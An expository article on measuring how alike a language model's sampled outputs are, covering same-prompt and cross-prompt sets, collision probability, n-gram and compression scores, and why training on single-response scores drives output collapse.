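# Measuring sameness across samples of language model output

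## What it means for a model's outputs to be the same

A language model is a program that continues text. It takes a prompt, which is any question or instruction in ordinary words, and produces a response. The same prompt sent twice usually gets differently worded responses, because the program picks its words partly at random. The two responses may still be much alike, and for about a decade researchers have been working on ways to measure how much a model's responses really differ.

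Take an invented case. The prompt is "Write the first sentence of a short story set in a lighthouse", and five tries bring back these:

- The old keeper had not left the island in nine years when the letter came.
- The old keeper had not lit the lamp in six weeks when the ship appeared.
- The old keeper had not heard a voice in twelve winters when the radio crackled.
- The old keeper had not opened the door in forty days when the stranger knocked.
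- The old keeper had not touched the logbook in three seasons when the bell rang.

Each sample is acceptable on its own. The grammar is sound, the setting is right, and a reader who saw only the fourth might well want to know who was at the door. The samples look much worse side by side because they open with the same five words, follow the same sentence pattern to the last verb, and share a single idea, that something interrupts an old keeper's long solitude.

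The way a language model generates text helps explain why its responses vary in some places and not in others. It builds a response out of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, and the process repeats with the longer text. Temperature is a setting that reshapes the probabilities before the draw. Near zero, the software picks the most likely token almost every time. At 1, the probabilities stay as the model gave them. Above 1, unlikely tokens get more of a chance, and at some point the text stops making sense. Many studies also use a cut-off called top-p, which limits the draw to the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen figure, such as 0.9. In the lighthouse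 sentences, the model seems to have given several verbs a real chance after "had not", but hardly anything except "old keeper" after "The".

The five sentences form a response set, meaning several outputs collected for comparison. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) treats such a set as a sample from all the responses a model might give in that context. This is the right view, because the five sentences matter mainly as evidence about the next thousand. Here they are evidence of cross-sample sameness, which is the degree to which the outputs in a response set repeat one another in wording, structure or ideas.

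### Form and content

The lighthouse sentences repeat one another in both form (wording and sentence structure) and content (meaning and ideas). In *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024) divide form into vocabulary and syntax. They considered adding style but left it out because they saw style as mostly a set of preferences in vocabulary and grammar.

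For wording, the basic unit is the n-gram, a run of n consecutive words or tokens. "The old keeper had" is a 4-gram, and all five sentences contain it. Sentence structure needs something more abstract, because "left the island" and "lit the lamp" have no content word in common and yet have the same build. A part-of-speech tag is a label for a word's grammatical role, such as determiner, adjective or noun. Replace every word in the five sentences with its tag and the result is one sequence, five times over. (Researchers call a tag sequence that keeps recurring across texts a template.)

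Either kind of variety can exist without the other. "The drunk architect had not checked the plans in two weeks when the tower leaned" keeps the pattern of the original five sentences but changes the story completely. "Nobody climbed those stairs any more, so who was humming?" uses new wording but returns to the story of interrupted solitude. Tevet and Berant paid people to write sets of both sorts. One of their questions was what somebody had missed in the first twenty minutes. A set with varied content included "Pretty much everything", "Nothing, really" and "Why do you even care?", whereas a set with uniform content included "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful". Counting words would show plenty of variety in the second set, even though its answers all mean much the same thing.

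Automatic comparisons of content usually use embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Cosine similarity treats each list as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The sentence about the letter and the sentence about the stranger's knock should score high together, and the one about the drunk architect should score lower with either. Tevet and Berant also compute cosine similarity between lists of n-gram counts, where it compares wording rather than meaning.

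The gap between form and content also appears in model output. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers per prompt from versions of Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers release a copy from each stage of training. After the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, the phrasing of the answers stayed varied, and even became more varied on open-ended tasks, while their embeddings became more similar. Karouzos and colleagues read this as many wordings for one meaning. That reading is fair, though another of their results complicates it a little. A classifier that looks for contradictions between pairs of texts still counted the models' stories as logically distinct, so whether two outputs have the same meaning depends on how finely one distinguishes meanings.

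Variety is only worth measuring in text that is good enough to use, as the lighthouse sentences are. Guo and colleagues point out that a model with random, untrained settings may produce a wide variety of words, but its text is useless.

### One prompt or many

The lighthouse set is a same-prompt set. A researcher could instead send five hundred different prompts and compare one response to each, which would be a cross-prompt set. The distinction in this form comes from Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), who call the two "per-input" and "across-input" diversity in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They measured both using the same samples, 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs at temperature 1. For the per-input figure, they scored each group of 16 separately and averaged the scores. For the across-input figure, they scored the first output from every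 group as a single set of 500.

Same-prompt and cross-prompt sets are close together in practice, but they detect different faults. If a model always gave the same answer to a given prompt but answered each prompt differently, its same-prompt sets would each consist of 16 identical texts. Its cross-prompt set would still look varied, because five hundred subjects bring five hundred vocabularies with them. Another model might offer sixteen quite different ideas for any story, but begin every story, email and product description with a clause about what somebody had not done in years. A same-prompt set of stories about lighthouses might reveal this habit, but it would take many prompts to show whether the habit is specific to that subject or general to the model.

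Somebody who works with one model for months seldom sends the same prompt twice, so they see its responses to different prompts (a cross-prompt set), one at a time. They are most likely to notice repeated form, such as an opening or turn of phrase that appears in Monday's cover letter and again in Thursday's birthday toast. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) describes templated structures and canned responses across documents as "readily noticeable". This remark is plausible, but it comes from the abstract and isn't supported by a study of users.

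Sameness across responses to the same prompt is harder for any single user to see, because the responses mostly go to different people. If thirty pupils ask for a lighthouse story, each may get one about an old keeper, but only the teacher who reads all thirty can see the repetition. The exception is a request that people like to repeat, such as asking for a joke. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* mentions the well-known complaint that ChatGPT has only a handful of jokes, which one person can discover by asking for several.

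Benchmarks usually compare several responses to the same prompt. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot. Guo and colleagues instead took one output per input, across thousands of inputs for each task, because they wanted to study a model's general linguistic habits. Jiang and colleagues sampled at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9, while Karouzos and colleagues used temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. A lower temperature by itself makes responses more alike, so scores from these studies can't be compared directly.

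A further difficulty with a same-prompt set is that the responses resemble each other partly because they share a prompt. Five human novelists writing about a lighthouse would also have included a lamp, the sea and some loneliness. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue against the work of Jiang and colleagues that a similarity score means little until one knows what score to expect from responses that share the prompt but express different ideas. That expected score is the baseline. It might come from human answers to the same prompt, or from pairs of model answers judged to differ in substance, and the choice can affect the conclusion.

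### One model or several

Jiang and colleagues distinguish intra-model repetition, where one model repeats itself, from inter-model homogeneity, where different models produce similar responses. Someone who is tired of one model's stories about lighthouse keepers can switch to another model, but this won't help if the second model writes them too. Similarly, pooling several models widens the range of ideas only if their responses differ.

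In their best-known illustration, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They plotted embeddings of the responses in two dimensions and saw two groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around time as a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues agree that the river metaphor dominates, but they find a long tail of rarer metaphors and no real second group.

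Similarity between models is easy to overinterpret because some of it may come from the prompt they share, so comparisons between models need a baseline at least as much as comparisons within one model do. It also matters how separate the models are. Jiang and colleagues report that two models gave an identical reply, beginning "Empower Your Journey", when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth. Both models belong to the Qwen family, from the Chinese company Alibaba, so the match seems to reflect their common origin rather than independent convergence. The study also found overlaps between models from unrelated companies, which are more interesting because a shared developer can't explain them.

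### Repetition inside a text, and where the measures came from

Repetition can also mean that a model gets stuck and writes the same phrase over and over within a single response. This can happen even when no two responses have anything in common. The lighthouse sentences have the opposite problem, since they resemble one another but none repeats a phrase within itself. The survey *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) lists one score for n-grams that recur within a text and others for the similarity between a text and the rest of its collection. Several popular scores can blur this distinction because they begin by joining all the texts into one long string. A phrase that one response repeats ten times then looks much like a phrase that ten responses use once each.

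The scores for repetition across texts were developed to address specific problems. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) describes a dialogue model, trained on film subtitles, whose top reply to "What are you doing?" was "I don't know". It had the same top reply to questions about its name and age. Li and colleagues observed that an occasional answer of this kind might go unnoticed, but an agent that always gives it will seem uncooperative. To track the problem, they counted distinct n-grams, the number of different words and word pairs in the replies relative to their total length. *Texygen* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2018) compares text generators trained against a second network that tries to tell generated text from real text. Such generators are prone to mode collapse, in which they produce only one output or a small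 family of near-copies. Translation researchers already used a score called BLEU to measure the overlap between a machine's sentence and a reference translation. Zhu and colleagues used the generator's own other sentences as the references and called the result Self-BLEU. *Self-Repetition in Abstractive Neural Summarizers* (Salkar, Trikalinos and colleagues, 2022) examines programs that write summaries. Earlier work had looked at phrases that recur within one summary. Salkar and colleagues looked for runs of four or more words that recur in summaries of different documents, and used human summaries as the baseline because journalists and scientists have stock phrases too. One program trained on scientific papers inserted "this paper reports the results of an investigation" into a news summary about a jailed killer. None of these three measures was originally designed for a set of responses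 to a single prompt, but most benchmarks now apply them or their descendants to such sets.

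## Why a check on single responses cannot detect sameness

Suppose a magazine editor wants to screen lighthouse openings automatically. She sets up a program that takes the prompt and one response, and returns 1 if the response is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. This is a per-response checker, which is any rule, classifier, reward model or judge that scores one output without seeing others from the same model. The program might apply a word limit or pass the response to another language model with a page of instructions. Either way, it computes a function f(prompt, response).

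She tries the check on two models. Model A always replies with the sentence about the old keeper and the letter. Model B has twenty quite different openings, all acceptable, and gives each with a probability of 1 in 20. Every response from both models passes, however many she tests.

A more sophisticated check on single responses won't help. For a given prompt, a model's average score is the sum of p(y) × f(y) over all possible responses y, where p(y) is the probability that the model gives response y and f(y) is the score the checker assigns to it. If twenty other models each always gave one of B's openings, and the editor picked one of these models at random for each request, she would get each opening as often as she does from B. Because the sum is linear in the probabilities, B's average score must equal the average of the twenty models' scores. An average can't exceed the highest score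 in it, so whatever f is, at least one model that always gives the same answer scores at least as well as B.

Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, state this as a general inequality. When texts are scored one at a time, a generator's expected score is at most the score of the best text, and it reaches that maximum by producing that text every time. They note that the inequality also applies to win rates, where a judge compares one response from the model with one from a fixed opponent.

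If the editor looked at more than the average, she would be comparing the scores of different responses, which is already a crude measurement of the set. For example, if f returned a word count and every response from model A scored 15, she would soon get suspicious.

### Measuring with pairs

The simplest number that distinguishes the two models is the collision probability, the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt are the same. If a model gives an answer with probability p, both responses will be that answer with probability p². Adding this up over all possible answers gives the collision probability, Σp², which is 1 for model A and 20 × (1/20)² = 0.05 for model B.

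An average of per-response scores cannot reproduce the collision probability, because the collision probability squares the probability of each response. Each of the twenty fixed models has a collision probability of 1, but their mixture, model B, has a collision probability of 0.05. If the collision probability were the average of some per-response score f, model B's would also be 1, the mean of the twenty models' values.

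*Multi-Observation Elicitation* (2017) puts a price on this. It asks which properties of a distribution one can learn by minimising a loss function over observations, and how many numbers one has to estimate along the way. For the square root of Σp², a loss function that takes two observations at a time needs only one number. With one observation at a time, no loss function does better than working out the entire distribution, which means 19 separate probabilities for 20 possible answers. For stories of several hundred words that is hopeless, whereas pairs are cheap. A set of n responses contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 16 responses give 120 pairs and 50 give 1,225, and the share of pairs that match estimates the collision probability. (The pairs overlap, so 1,225 of them carry much less information than 1,225 fresh ones would.)

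Collision probabilities are hard to picture, so researchers often convert them to an effective number, which is the number of equally common kinds of response that would give the same measured diversity. This can be calculated as the inverse of the collision probability, 1/Σp², or as the exponential of the Shannon entropy, exp(−Σ p ln p). The two agree when all the answers are equally common, but otherwise they can differ a lot. For example, if a model gives one opening 60% of the time and eight others 5% of the time each, the effective number is about 2.6 by the first formula and 4.5 by the second.

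| Model | Pass rate | Collision probability | Effective number, 1/Σp² | Effective number, exp(entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one answer | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: twenty equal answers | 100% | 0.05 | 20 | 20 |
| C: one at 60%, eight at 5% | 100% | 0.38 | 2.6 | 4.5 |

Squaring makes small probabilities almost vanish, so the first version mostly reflects the common answers. The entropy version gives the rare ones more weight.

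Schaeffer and colleagues use the entropy version of the effective number in their study of metaphors about time. Of their 750 responses, 617 offered a single metaphor, and 85.1% of these compared time to a river. The effective number for these responses was 1.86, or about 1.37 if calculated as the inverse of the sum of squared shares. A value near two can come from two equally common answers or from one dominant answer and several rare ones, so neither figure means that the models have roughly two metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore read the effective number together with the share of the top answer, which seems sensible. When they included the responses that listed several metaphors, the effective number rose to 6.23, although the river still appeared in 80.5% of all responses.

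All of this needs a rule for when two answers are the same. The five lighthouse sentences are five different strings, so exact matching finds no collision among them. Rao's quadratic entropy gets round this by replacing the yes-or-no match with a degree of dissimilarity. If d(i, j) is the dissimilarity of responses i and j, then

Q = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ pⱼ d(i, j)

which is the mean dissimilarity of two responses drawn at random. Let d be 0 for identical answers and 1 for all others, and Q is simply 1 minus the collision probability, so 0 for model A and 0.95 for model B.

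Pairwise diversity scores are mostly estimates of Q (or of its complement, mean similarity) with different choices of d. Tevet and Berant describe a general method, which is to average any measure of similarity between two sentences over all pairs in the set and reverse the sign. The measure can be n-gram overlap, cosine similarity between embeddings, or Self-BLEU if it compares sentences two at a time. The share of distinct n-grams and the compression ratio are computed from the joined texts rather than from pairs, but they also need the whole set.

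Comparing published figures requires a small correction because the formula for Q also pairs each response with itself, and these pairs have a dissimilarity of zero. For 50 responses, Schaeffer and colleagues give the mean cosine similarity between different responses as 1 − (50/49) × Q. Their average Q within one model, 0.191, corresponds to a mean similarity of 0.805.

With cosine dissimilarity, if every model contributes the same number of responses, the Q of the pooled responses equals the average Q within each model plus a term for the differences between models. Schaeffer and colleagues found a pooled Q of 0.341 for fifteen models across twelve topics. Differences between the models account for 0.150 of that, and the average Q within a single model is the remaining 0.191, so by this measure a little over half of the pooled variety is variety within single models.

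### How many samples it takes

Suppose a stock opening appears in 60% of one model's answers and 6% of another's, and an editor reads one answer from each. There is a 56% chance that she finds the opening in the first answer and not in the second, but she has no reason to remark on it, because it is a good opening. With ten answers from each model, she can see the repetition. The chance that at least two of the ten use the opening is over 99% for the first model and about 12% for the second.

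She needs more answers to estimate the rates. If she counts the opening in 60 of 100 answers from the first model and 6 of 100 from the second, the 95% confidence intervals are 50% to 69% and 2.8% to 12.5%, so the two models are easy to tell apart. These intervals use Wilson's method, which works well for small percentages. Smaller differences take far more data to detect. If a third model used the opening in 12 of 100 answers, its interval would be 7% to 20%, which overlaps the second model's. With 1,000 answers from each model, the intervals for 6% and 12% narrow to 4.7–7.6% and 10.1–14.2%, which no longer overlap.

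These figures assume that she drew the answers independently, in separate conversations, and chose the phrase in advance. If she instead picks the most common opening in the hundred answers, the rate she finds will tend to be too high, and she should check it on a fresh sample.

### Training on a single-response score

Linearity matters even more when f is used as a training signal. In reinforcement learning, software samples responses from a model, scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. If the only aim is a high average score, the model can do no better than give the top-scoring response every time. If twenty responses tie for the top score, any mixture of them has the same average, so f neither rewards nor penalises variety. But exact ties are rare when a reward model returns decimals. If the letter sentence scores 0.91 and the other nineteen score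 0.90, the average is highest when everyone gets the letter sentence.

Franca and Tong wrote deliberately silly programs to test generative perplexity, a score for how predictable a text is to a fixed language model, where lower is supposed to be better. One program outputs the same text every time, a repeating list of the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency. It scored 19.6 on a benchmark of web text, close to the 17.1 of real text and better than all but one of twelve trained generators. As a safeguard, many researchers also report the entropy of the tokens within each sample. The program had the highest entropy of all, because 400 different tokens make a varied vocabulary. Both measures are calculated one text at a time, so neither can detect that the outputs are identical. Self-BLEU, which compares texts, was 1.000, the worst possible value.

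Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the model as it was before this round of training. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p ln(p/p₀), where p is the trained model's probability of a response, p₀ is the reference model's, and β sets the strength. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best strategy under this objective, which gives each response a probability proportional to p₀ exp(f/β), where f is the response's score. Two responses with equal scores therefore keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the reference model.

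Starting from model B, suppose one opening scores 0.1 higher than the other nineteen. With β at 0.1, its probability rises from 5% to 12.5%, and the effective number of openings (the inverse of the sum of squared probabilities) falls from 20 to about 18. With a weaker penalty of the same kind, β at 0.02, its probability rises to 89% and the effective number falls to 1.3.

The penalty can do this because it depends on the whole distribution of outputs rather than scoring each text separately. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that it amounts to a bonus for the entropy of the model's outputs plus a term for their probability under the reference model, and entropy isn't linear in the output probabilities. The same paper proves that under such a penalty every action keeps some probability if the reference model gave it some, and describes this as avoiding mode collapse.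 The guarantee is weak, because in the example with β at 0.02, each of the other nineteen openings still has a probability of 0.6%, but few readers would ever see one. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) seems more accurate when it argues that the pressure to collapse comes from maximising the expected score, and that the KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. Another limitation is that the penalty preserves whatever spread the reference model had. If that model already wrote about old keepers 60% of the time, equal scores would keep it at 60%.

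### Checkers that know about other responses

Some checks on a single text do catch repetition across a collection, but they rely on prior knowledge of that collection. A list of overused phrases is one example. The software that accompanies *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* has a function that takes one text and returns the recurring part-of-speech patterns in it. Another function must first extract those patterns from the whole collection, and it counts a sequence as a pattern only if more than two texts contain it. Such a list catches only the repetition already found. A checker that rejects "The old keeper had not" can eliminate that phrase from a model's outputs, but the model can then begin every story with "Nobody had told the lighthouse keeper", which is not on the list.

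A judge that marks down clichés may well recognise the river of time as worn out, since the metaphor is common in human writing. But to recognise that an otherwise fresh opening has become one model's habit, the judge would need to have seen that model's other outputs.

Some checkers judge several samples together. The idea is about ten years old and comes from image generation, where researchers also trained generators against a second network and ran into mode collapse. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016) proposed having the second network judge examples in combination. Along with each example, the network receives the sum of that example's similarities to the others in the batch. *PacGAN* (2017) simplified this by packing several samples into a single input, on the grounds that such networks are less powerful when they receive one sample at a time.

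Language-model judges can do the same when they get groups of responses. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), GPT-4o-mini compared two models' groups of answers to school mathematics problems. It gave one model 0.2 out of 1 for diversity, with the criticism that most of the answers used phrases like "To solve this problem, we'll break it down". *RISE-RL* (2026) gives its judge two sets of six responses to a creative-writing prompt and asks which set is more varied in expression. It tells the judge to ignore which set has the best individual response and any similarities that the prompt imposes.

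Other methods score one response against sampled alternatives. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each response's quality score by the share of the other responses to the prompt that differ from it in meaning. In the paper's example, a model writes four short jokes about programming, and two of them turn on the double meaning of "bug". Each of these two differs from two of the other three jokes, so its diversity is 2/3, while the remaining jokes get 3/3. The Sui Generis score for stories measures how often a plot element recurs in the model's alternative continuations. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) uses a language model to measure how unpredictable a response still is given the others. The result depends on the scoring model, since a stronger one may detect patterns that a weaker one misses.

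Each of these scores has the form g(y, others). When the others come from the same model, averaging g means averaging over pairs or larger groups of responses. The average then depends again on squares (or higher powers) of the probabilities, so the linear argument no longer applies.

Another exception needs no second text. If the score for a response y is the probability p(y) that the model assigned to it, the average score over the model's own outputs is Σ p(y) × p(y), which is the collision probability. But p(y) measures how common the response is among all the model's responses, so this score also includes information about the population. In practice it helps little with long texts, because every exact wording has a tiny probability even if the model always tells the same story.

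### Quality scores beside diversity scores

The formal argument shows only that a per-response score need not reveal sameness. In practice, low scores might still accompany sameness, for example if repetitive models also write badly.

Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, warned that human ratings capture quality but not diversity. Their metric, HUSE, combines human judgements with statistical evaluation to estimate how often the best possible classifier would fail to tell machine sentences from human ones. On summaries and casual conversation, HUSE detected defects in diversity that human evaluation alone missed. Annealing, a technique for improving quality, lowered the HUSE score because it made the outputs less diverse.

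An appendix to *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* compares diversity scores with two standard quality scores for news summaries. ROUGE-1 counts the words that a summary shares with a human reference, and BERTScore compares the two by their embeddings. Each model contributes one average per score. Both quality scores correlated only weakly with the compression ratio and with a BERTScore-based measure of similarity between summaries. Both had a moderate negative correlation with Self-BLEU, meaning that models closer to the references tended to repeat themselves less. These results fit the claim that quality scores don't capture repetition, but they are weak evidence because the study covers only six models. Only two of them, Mistral and StableBeluga, had a Self-BLEU above 0.002 on either set of articles, so the correlation with Self-BLEU must depend largely on those two.

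Franca and Tong had a large language model, Nemotron, judge pairs of texts from different generators without knowing their sources, and used the results to give each generator a chess-style rating. CoBit-M was by far the most repetitive of the twelve trained generators, with a Self-BLEU of 0.545 against 0.050 for real text, yet it ranked third in Nemotron's ratings. Nine human evaluators placed it ninth, though their ratings rest on 300 comparisons of 35-word excerpts and can only sort the generators into broad tiers. Across all the generators, preference ratings correlated weakly or negatively with diversity.

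Few people use anything like those experimental generators, but Li, Zhang and colleagues worked with Llama models that already served as chat assistants. They trained these models with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to each prompt (eight here), scores each separately, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GRPO compares the responses' scores but not their texts. The researchers also trained the same models with their own diversity-weighted reward. The table gives the win rate on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4o judges responses against another model's, and two set-level measures from the NoveltyBench benchmark.

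| Model and training | Win rate | Answers distinct in meaning | Distinct 4-grams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, before | 31.9% | 5.28 | 93.9% |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 | 92.8% |
| Llama 8B, diversity-weighted | 55.2% | 5.49 | 96.0% |
| Llama 70B, before | 44.6% | 2.95 | 91.7% |
| Llama 70B, GRPO | 73.3% | 2.31 | 94.6% |
| Llama 70B, diversity-weighted | 80.4% | 4.26 | 95.3% |

GRPO raised the smaller model's win rate by half but removed more than half of its distinct answers. Anyone tracking only the win rate would have seen only improvement. The diversity-weighted reward raised both figures, so quality can improve without reducing variety, at least in this experiment. Some of its advantage in distinct answers is expected, because the reward's classifier was trained on the same human labels as the benchmark's classifier. This overlap doesn't affect the comparison between GRPO and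 the original models.

The last column shows that a set-level measure can also miss sameness. The share of distinct 4-grams hardly changed when the smaller model's answers collapsed, and it rose in the larger model.

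## Counting repeated words and compressing the text

The share of distinct 4-grams hardly changed in that experiment, even though the answers became much more alike in meaning. It is one of several scores that use only the surface of the text, either by counting repeated words and phrases or by measuring how much a file shrinks when compressed. These scores need no judge, and most run fast. Most also depend heavily on text length, which makes many comparisons between models hard to interpret.

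### Distinct words and phrases

Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a response set divided by the total number of n-grams. *Tree Reward-Aligned Search for TReASURe in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports it in this standard form for single words, pairs and triples. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, the five lighthouse sentences contain 75 words, 38 of them different, so distinct-1 is 38/75, or 0.51. They contain 70 word pairs, 50 of them different, so distinct-2 is 50/70, or 0.71. Distinct-4 is 52/60, or 0.87.

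That last score seems far too high for five sentences that share a pattern and a plot. A single new word changes every n-gram that includes it, so only two of the twelve 4-grams in each sentence ("the old keeper had" and "old keeper had not") appear in the others. Scores for longer n-grams therefore tend to cluster near the top of the scale. Among the simpler comparison methods in the TReASURe paper, distinct-1 ranges from about 56% to 64%, but distinct-3 stays between 93% and 94%.

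The n-gram diversity score adds up the ratios for all lengths from one to four:

NGD = Σ (different n-grams) / (all n-grams), for n = 1, 2, 3, 4

The lighthouse set scores 2.96 out of a possible 4. The formula applies to the responses joined into one string, so a few n-grams, such as "letter came the", span two responses. These are nearly always new, which raises the score slightly, from 2.90 to 2.96.

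All these ratios fall as the amount of text grows, even if the writing stays the same. Distinct-1 is 0.87 for the first lighthouse sentence, 0.63 for the first two together, and 0.51 for all five. If the model kept adding six new words in every sentence, a hundred sentences would score about 0.41.

*Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) proposes a correction, the expectation-adjusted distinct score. It divides the number of different words by the number that random draws from the vocabulary would be expected to produce:

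EAD = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

N is the number of different words, C the total number of words and V the size of the vocabulary. The term ((V − 1)/V)^C is the chance that a given word is never drawn in C random draws. With a vocabulary of 30,000, 75 random draws would produce 74.9 different words on average, so the lighthouse score stays at 0.51. The correction matters more in large sets. Suppose 75,000 words of output contain 6,000 different words. The plain score is 0.08, but 75,000 random draws would produce only about 27,500 different words, so the adjusted score is 0.22.

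To test the correction, the paper drew sets of 2,000 responses of equal length from existing dialogue collections. The plain score fell roughly linearly as the responses got longer, while the adjusted score stayed steady. The adjustment is only approximate because the formula treats every word in the vocabulary as equally likely, whereas a few words like "the" make up a large share of real text. The adjusted score also depends on V, so two adjusted scores are comparable only if they assume the same vocabulary.

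Another way to deal with length is to use a moving-average type-token ratio. The type-token ratio, an older name for distinct-1, is the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words. The moving-average version calculates this ratio in a fixed-size window at each position along the text, then averages the results. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of which chatbot answers French users prefer, uses a 50-token window because the plain ratio tends to fall as answers get longer.

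A moving average solves the length problem but misses most of the repetition between responses. With a window of 15 words, the length of one sentence, the lighthouse set scores 0.88. The average of the five sentences' own ratios is also 0.88, so the shared opening has no effect on the score. A 50-word window would span three of these sentences, but if the responses were 300 words long, about five windows in six would fall inside a single response. Guo and colleagues avoided moving averages for this reason and calculated one ratio over all the outputs.

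### Overlap between pairs of responses

Self-BLEU measures the shares of a response's words, word pairs, triples and 4-grams that also occur in another response. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares, with a penalty if the response is too short. Scoring the sentence about the ship against the one about the letter gives shares of 9/15, 5/14, 3/13 and 2/12, with a geometric mean of 0.30. The average over the lighthouse set is also 0.30. Because the shares are multiplied, two texts with no 4-gram in common score zero, however many words they have in common, unless the software smooths the result.

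ROUGE-L is more tolerant. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The ship and letter sentences share "the old keeper had not … the … in … when the", which is 9 of their 15 words, so they score 0.6. Averaging over all pairs gives a homogenization score:

hom(D) = Σ sim(d, d′) / (|D| × (|D| − 1))

where |D| is the number of responses and the sum covers every ordered pair of different responses. For the lighthouse set it is 0.57. Anyone who copies the formula from *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* should know that it omits the factor |D|. The scores in its tables are clearly averages, since 500 texts would otherwise produce figures hundreds of times larger.

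Self-repetition, the score that Salkar and colleagues introduced, uses only 4-grams. It is based on how many other responses contain each 4-gram in a response. The response's score is the natural logarithm of 1 plus the sum of these counts, and the set's score is the average over its responses. Each lighthouse sentence has two 4-grams that occur in all four others, which gives ln(8 + 1), or 2.20.

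| Score | Lighthouse set | Value with no repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | 0.51 | 1 |
| Distinct-2 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Distinct-4 | 0.87 | 1 |
| N-gram diversity score | 2.96 | 4 |
| Moving-average type-token ratio, 15-word window | 0.88 | 1 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.30 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L homogenization | 0.57 | 0 |
| Self-repetition of 4-grams | 2.20 | 0 |

Of these scores, ROUGE-L comes closest to registering the common frame of the five sentences, because it can skip over the words that change.

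### How gzip measures repetition

Repetition also makes a file easier to compress. The program gzip works through a file from start to finish and replaces each stretch of characters that has occurred before with a pointer, a pair of numbers giving the length of the repeated string and the distance back to the earlier copy. When the lighthouse sentences are in one file with a space between them, the first 24 characters of the second sentence ("The old keeper had not l"), a third of its length, become the pair (24, 75), meaning "copy 24 characters from 75 characters back". Later in the sentence, the 11 characters of "s when the " become another pointer. A second step, Huffman coding, shortens the file further by giving the most common symbols the shortest codes.

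The compression ratio is then

CR = size of the joined texts / size after compression

If the texts differ, gzip has less to copy, the compressed file is larger, and the ratio falls. The ratio stays well above 1 even for varied English, because any text reuses letters and common words. Human-written news summaries score about 2.3 in the comparison described below, so a model's ratio needs to be compared with a human baseline like this one.

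Papers define the compression ratio in two opposite ways. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* uses both. Its introduction describes the ratio as compressed size over original size, but its formula puts the original size on top, and its results, all above 1, follow the formula. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) uses the same formula. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) puts the compressed size on top and reports 0.541 for human text and 0.587 for machine text. The inverses are 1.85 and 1.70, so the human text in that study was more repetitive. A reader who assumed the other definition would conclude the opposite. The quickest way to tell which definition a paper uses is to check whether its figures are above or below 1.

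A less obvious problem is that gzip can link a phrase to an earlier copy only if that copy is within the previous 32K bytes, or about 5,500 words of English. The specification of its compression format, from the internet standards body IETF, sets this limit.

*Clustering with Compression for the Historian* uses a compression-based distance that should be close to 0 for identical texts and close to 1 for unrelated ones. With gzip, the distance between a text of about 39,000 words and itself was 0.97, because by the time the program reached the second copy, the matching passage in the first was too far back for gzip to match. *Common Pitfalls Using the Normalized Compression Distance* (2005) examines how the size of the texts affects the precision of such distances, for gzip and for compressors of two other types.

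Because of this limit, the compression ratio of a response set depends on the order of the texts. Suppose a collection, like that of Jiang and colleagues, has 50 responses to each of 100 prompts, and each response is 300 words long, or about 1,800 bytes. If the file is sorted by prompt, gzip can compare a response with roughly the 18 before it, most of which answer the same prompt. If the same texts are instead arranged with the first response to every prompt, then the second response to every prompt, and so on, the nearest response to the same prompt is 180,000 bytes back, so the ratio would reflect only repetition across prompts. Borbely (2015) lists several properties that compression distances rely on, including that joining two texts in either order should give the same compressed size. Borbely questions whether real compressors have these properties, particularly on large files.

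The compression ratio also depends on the size of the set. Very small sets score low because the first response has no earlier text to copy from. The ratio rises as added responses give gzip more text to search. But gzip searches only the previous 32K bytes, so once the file is much longer than that, adding responses no longer gives it more text to search at any one point. A distinct-n score has no such limit and keeps falling as the set grows.

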